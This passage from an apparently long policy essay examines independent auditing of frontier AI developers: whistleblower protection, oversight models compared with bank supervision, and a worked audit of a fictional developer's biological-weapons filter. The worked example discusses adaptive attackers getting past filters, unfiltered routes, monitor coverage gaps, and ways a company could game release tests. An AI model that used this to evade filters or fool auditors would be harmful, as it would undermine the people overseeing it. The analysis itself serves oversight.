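Developers might seek legal protection in return for submitting to audits. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them. This could attract developers to a voluntary scheme, but it would also give a company with a careless certifier more protection from lawsuits by people it had harmed than a company with no certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed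 system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Staff who speak to auditors

Some of an auditor's best evidence comes from employees, who may be risking their jobs by giving it. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling advanced AI. He said in an interview that June that OpenAI had accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a document about future safety measures for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about poor security, and had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

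OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It disputed many of his claims, including his description of its security. An outsider can't tell which account is right. A company may well have to dismiss someone who shares confidential plans. But other employees could reasonably conclude from the case that discussing safety with outsiders is dangerous, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

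Until May 2024, OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

California's SB 53 now protects employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. Private auditors are not on that list. An engineer who told METR or Apollo that a monitor had been off might therefore have less protection than one who told the government, even if the auditor were the only outsider who understood what that meant.

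The AI Evaluator Forum asks for private conversations between evaluators and staff, but it demands protection from retaliation only for the evaluators. Legislators could protect staff who report to an accredited auditor in the same way as those who report to the state. Developers could protect them sooner by writing a promise not to retaliate into their contracts with evaluators and staff.

### Three models of oversight, and the comparison with banks

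The proposals for AI audits mostly follow one of three models.

| | Private auditors under public oversight | State inspectors | Evaluators the developer admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Accounts of US listed companies | Supervision of large US banks | METR at Anthropic |
| Who chooses them | The company's independent directors, from registered firms | The agency | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | The agency, often from compulsory fees | Donors in METR's case; the developer in Accenture's |
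| Who can end the work | The company, but it must tell investors | The agency | The developer |
| What they can do | Refuse a clean opinion | Order changes and, in extreme cases, close the bank | Report |
| What the public sees | The opinion | Very little | A report, after redactions |

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to bank supervisors. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, told CNBC that the two differ fundamentally. According to 凤凰网, she said that supervisors based inside large banks can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management. Evaluators like METR can only investigate and report. If an AI company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she thinks they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set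 up without anyone's help.

Hill is right about power, but METR has one advantage over a bank supervisor, which is that it can tell the public what it found, subject to redactions. This lets it put pressure on a company through customers, investors and politicians. Supervisors' reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating.

Powers also do little good if supervisors don't use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved criticisms of it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Hill acknowledged that supervisors have missed major failures and been criticised for being too close to the banks. Governments can also weaken supervisors. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that recent federal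 policies had made it harder for supervisors to criticise banks, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted those policies withdrawn.

The European Union is closest to having state inspectors for AI. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules in April that would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model's weights and the computers it runs on, with every level of access the developer gives its own employees. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only with Anthropic's consent.

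The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic gives American developers a particular reason to fear state inspectors. An administration in a dispute with a company could use inspections to punish it, or go easy on one it favoured. Private auditors overseen by a public board would be harder to use for political ends, and they could pay enough to hire people who understand the systems. But they would still depend on the companies they audit for income unless a central fund paid them.

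The models can be combined fairly naturally. Private teams would do most of the technical examination, while the state would guarantee their access, re-check a sample of their work and act on their findings. The nuclear industry's own inspectors and the federal regulator divided the work roughly this way at Peach Bottom.

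## A worked example: auditing one claim about a filter

Even an auditor with guaranteed access can only check a statement that is precise enough to be shown false. Fernhill, a fictional frontier developer, announces, "Our filter prevents serious help with biological weapons, and we release no model without it." This statement contains at least five claims, and an auditor might find four of them true and one false.

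### From one sentence to five claims

People who write safety cases face the same task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a safety case four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start with the claim that an AI assistant doesn't raise a certain risk above a set threshold. They break it into smaller, testable claims, for instance that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use, and that the safeguards will stay in place. An auditor can break down Fernhill's sentence in a similar way.

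| Claim | Evidence | Access | Test | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter fails on at most 1 in 10,000 harmful requests | Graded answers to requests Fernhill has never seen | Ordinary accounts, with permission to test | Send the requests and count the failures | A failure rate clearly above the limit |
| The tested filter is the one in use | Version records and settings | Fernhill's servers | Compare the files, then repeat some tests on the live service | A different file, threshold or result |
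| The filter covers every route to the model | A list of routes and exemptions, and traffic logs | Billing, computing and filter records | Compare the number of answers the model gave with the number the filter checked | Unfiltered answers on any route |
| The weights are protected | Access lists, copying logs and reports of past break-in exercises | Security systems and staff | Have a separate team try to reach a decoy copy | A copy outside the protected systems, or a break-in nobody noticed |
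| Fernhill would hold back a model that failed | Test results, decision records and old versions of the policy | Confidential files and interviews | Compare past decisions with the policy in force at the time | A release after a failed test |

Fernhill never mentioned 1 in 10,000. "Prevents" suggests a failure rate of zero, which testing cannot establish, so the auditor has to get Fernhill to commit to a number before testing starts. The two also have to agree on what "serious help" means. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is "no agreed way" to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

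The choice of requests and definitions can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, without its filters, responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's own test. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two figures are compatible because the requests were different, and answering a request that SecureBio wanted refused might still give an attacker little help. But an auditor who used only Fernhill's test set would accept Fernhill's view of what counts as dangerous.

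### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the auditor's specialists write 300 new requests, send them to Fernhill's public model and get no serious help. The failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure might not occur in 300 tries. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula that medical researchers use when none of their patients has a particular side effect. For n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

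upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 clean tests, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The true rate may be far lower than 1%, but 300 tests can't show that. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound, a shortcut drug-safety specialists call the rule of 3.

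If a filter fails on 1% of requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Keeping that chance below 1% requires a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 10,000, which is why the auditor asked Fernhill for that limit. Showing that the filter meets this limit takes about 30,000 tests with no failures.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
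|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to support the same limit to about 47,000, with no second failure. The auditor should decide in advance how to handle a failure, because an auditor who keeps adding tests until the results look good will sometimes pass a filter that should fail.

The tests also have to be independent. If the specialists wrote only 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the filter might treat all ten versions alike. The auditor would then learn about as much as from 30 tests, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%.

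Aircraft engineers have the same problem on a far larger scale, since some of their equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long test runs more practical. Confidence then depends more on whether the test can be trusted. Fernhill's auditor would have the same worry, because nobody is going to grade 30,000 answers about biology by hand. An automatic grader that overlooked one kind of harmful answer would pass every answer of that kind. Specialists would need to grade a sample themselves and compare their results with the grader's.

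### Why attackers are not random draws

These figures all assume that each attempt has the same small chance of success, whatever happened before. But a person trying to get past the filter learns from each refusal, drops what fails, and may borrow a method that worked for someone else. Their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. The auditor wrote the 30,000 test requests in advance, so they may include nothing like that hundredth attempt.

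Successes can also share a cause. If someone needs two answers and has an independent 1% chance of getting each, the chance of getting both is 1 in 10,000. But if a single weakness in the filter would yield both, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for AI agents. It points out that a clean record applies to real use only if the chances of success measured in the test are at least as high as those in real use at every stage, whatever happened before it, which the test can't check.

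Their calculations also show that the risk depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. They took a published test of a four-step task in which an AI agent had failed all ten tries at each step, and calculated how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer was 185 if every failure sent it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it kept the steps it had completed. A person questioning a chatbot is usually closer to the second situation, since a refusal doesn't erase the answers they already have.

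The developer may also have tuned its system to pass, so Fernhill's auditor should keep the requests secret. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) treats such tuning as a separate case.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effort needed to get past the filter instead of a pass rate. Skilled testers attack the filter however they like, and the developer records how many dangerous requests each tester has gotten answered by the end of each hour. If the real service would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. Experts then estimate how many would-be attackers would keep going that long. The testers keep working after release to catch new methods.

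This is a better test of the filter against people who adapt, but it also has weaknesses. *Safety Cases* (2024) concedes that "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors", so the developer has to argue that its testers are at least about as good as the attackers they stand in for. Estimating risk from the hours is harder still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Fernhill's auditor should report both the hours and the failure rate, but present neither as the probability of an attack.

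### The version, the routes and the weights

Auditors can check the version fairly easily once they are inside the company. They compare the hash of the filter they tested with the hash of the one on the live servers, check the threshold and other settings, and resend some of the requests from accounts that Fernhill can't identify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state the exact model version and which safeguards were on.

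Those details can change what a result means. In April 2026 SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filter switched off, so its results describe the model and not the filter.

The number of routes may matter more than the filter's quality. Suppose the filter fails on only 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, but 1% of harmful requests reach the model by an unfiltered route. About 1% of all harmful requests then get through, which is a hundred times Fernhill's limit, and improving the filter would barely reduce that share.

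The auditor therefore needs an independent count of the model's answers. If computing records show that the model gave 500 million answers in March and the filter's log has 497 million entries, Fernhill has to explain the other 3 million. Some may come from harmless automatic checks, and others from exempt customers, contractors or the company's researchers.

Real developers offer the same model to different users on different terms. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some filters lifted for approved users. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters. "We release no model without it" would therefore have been false for Anthropic, although "we give no unvetted user the model without it" might have been true. Fernhill may have equally good reasons for its exemptions, but it should include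 those exemptions in its claim.

Products built on a model also belong on the list of routes. Only users vetted by Anthropic have direct access to Mythos 5.1, but the model also powers the Claude Security scanner, so an auditor would have to find out whether anyone could get biological information through the scanner. Coverage can also depend on which programming interface a customer uses. OpenAI discloses in its Astra system card that its new misbehaviour monitor doesn't cover one of its interfaces.

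The claim about the weights is the hardest to confirm. If a hired team reaches a decoy copy without anyone noticing, the protection has failed, but even if the team gives up after a month, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed. The auditor can report that Fernhill encrypts every copy it knows about, that only 12 people can open one, and that the logs contain no unexplained transfers, but can't rule out that someone stole a copy and altered the logs.

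### Checking the release gate

The last claim is about what Fernhill would do, and the best available evidence is its past release decisions. Suppose it made 40 in the past two years, including releases to its own staff. If one broke the policy, a random sample of ten would miss it 75% of the time. With so few decisions, the auditor should read all 40. At a larger company, the auditor could read every decision where the result was close to the limit, the schedule was tight or someone granted an exception, and a random sample of the rest.

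Brundage and colleagues list release checklists, escalation logs and decision records among the documents to examine. For each release, the auditor builds a timeline showing when the test finished, who saw the result, who approved the launch, and what the policy said that day. STREAM asks developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting results before release. Fernhill's executives probably didn't read a 90-page report if they approved the launch 20 minutes after receiving it.

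The most useful record is of a decision where following the policy was expensive. Suppose Fernhill's policy allows at most 5 failures in its own test of 50,000 requests, and last autumn the filter for a new model failed 9 times while a large customer was waiting. If Fernhill delayed the launch by three weeks, retrained the filter and lost the contract, that would be good evidence that Fernhill enforces its limit.

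The auditor might instead find from the files that Fernhill raised the limit to 10 two days before the launch. The release would then have complied with the policy, and only someone who compared the policy's old and new versions would see the problem. Or staff might have repeated the test with fresh requests until the filter passed. A filter that really fails 8 times in 50,000 has about a 19% chance of passing a single run, but a 65% chance of passing at least one of five. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks whether testers ran an evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. The auditor can find out from computing records, which show every run, including those missing from the safety team's report.

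An auditor could examine a decision described in OpenAI's Astra card in the same way. OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for internal use of its most capable models and paused work that didn't meet them until it complied. The records should show which projects stopped, for how long, and whether any important one received an exception. OpenAI also says that the card's public account of its safeguards summarises an internal report that informed the decision to launch. An auditor would want to compare the two to see whether the summary left out any doubts.

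If all 40 of Fernhill's models passed easily, Fernhill never had to choose between its policy and a sale. The auditor could then say that Fernhill had followed the policy, but not that it would do so under pressure.

### Three conclusions an auditor could sign

With a few weeks of query access, the auditor could sign this:

> We sent 300 new requests to Fernhill's public model from ordinary accounts. No answer gave serious help, as defined in our report. We are 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of this kind was below 1%. This does not show that the rate was within Fernhill's limit of 1 in 10,000. We did not test the filter against people who adapt their attempts, and we did not examine other routes, the weights or any release decision.

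Several months of internal access would support a much broader opinion:

> In our opinion, Fernhill's claim was right for the past two years, except that 14 approved laboratories and one internal research team used the model without the filter. The filter in use matched the one we tested, which had no failures in 30,000 new requests. Six testers spent 900 hours trying to get past it and obtained no serious help. Fernhill followed its policy in all 40 release decisions and once delayed a model, losing a contract as a result. We found no sign that anyone had copied the weights, but cannot rule it out. We assumed that Fernhill's records were genuine. This opinion lapses if Fernhill changes the filter, its settings or the exemptions.

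If Fernhill refused to hand over key records, the auditor would have to write something like this:

> Fernhill let us test its public filter, which had no failures in 300 requests. It refused to show us its release records, its list of internal models or its exemptions, and declined our offer to read them at its offices. We therefore give no opinion on whether Fernhill releases models without the filter, or whether it would hold back a model that failed.

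The public versions would have to leave out the biological requests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, which adds a statement to the public report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also separates what the public should see from what developers should share more narrowly. Readers could still learn how many requests there were, who wrote and graded them, and how often the graders disagreed.

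Only the opinion based on internal access supports a conclusion about governance, and only a narrow one. Fernhill followed its own release rule for two years, including once when doing so was expensive. A regulator could reasonably inspect Fernhill less often than a company without such a record. The regulator could not conclude that outside rules were unnecessary, because the auditors didn't examine whether 1 in 10,000 was strict enough, how Fernhill handled other dangers, or what its competitors were doing.

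The 300 clean tests support no conclusion about governance, since a company could get that result and still ignore its own policy. The refusal doesn't prove that Fernhill broke its promise, but a regulator with the power to demand the records would have good reason to do so. Customers shouldn't rely on the second half of Fernhill's sentence until someone independent has read those records.
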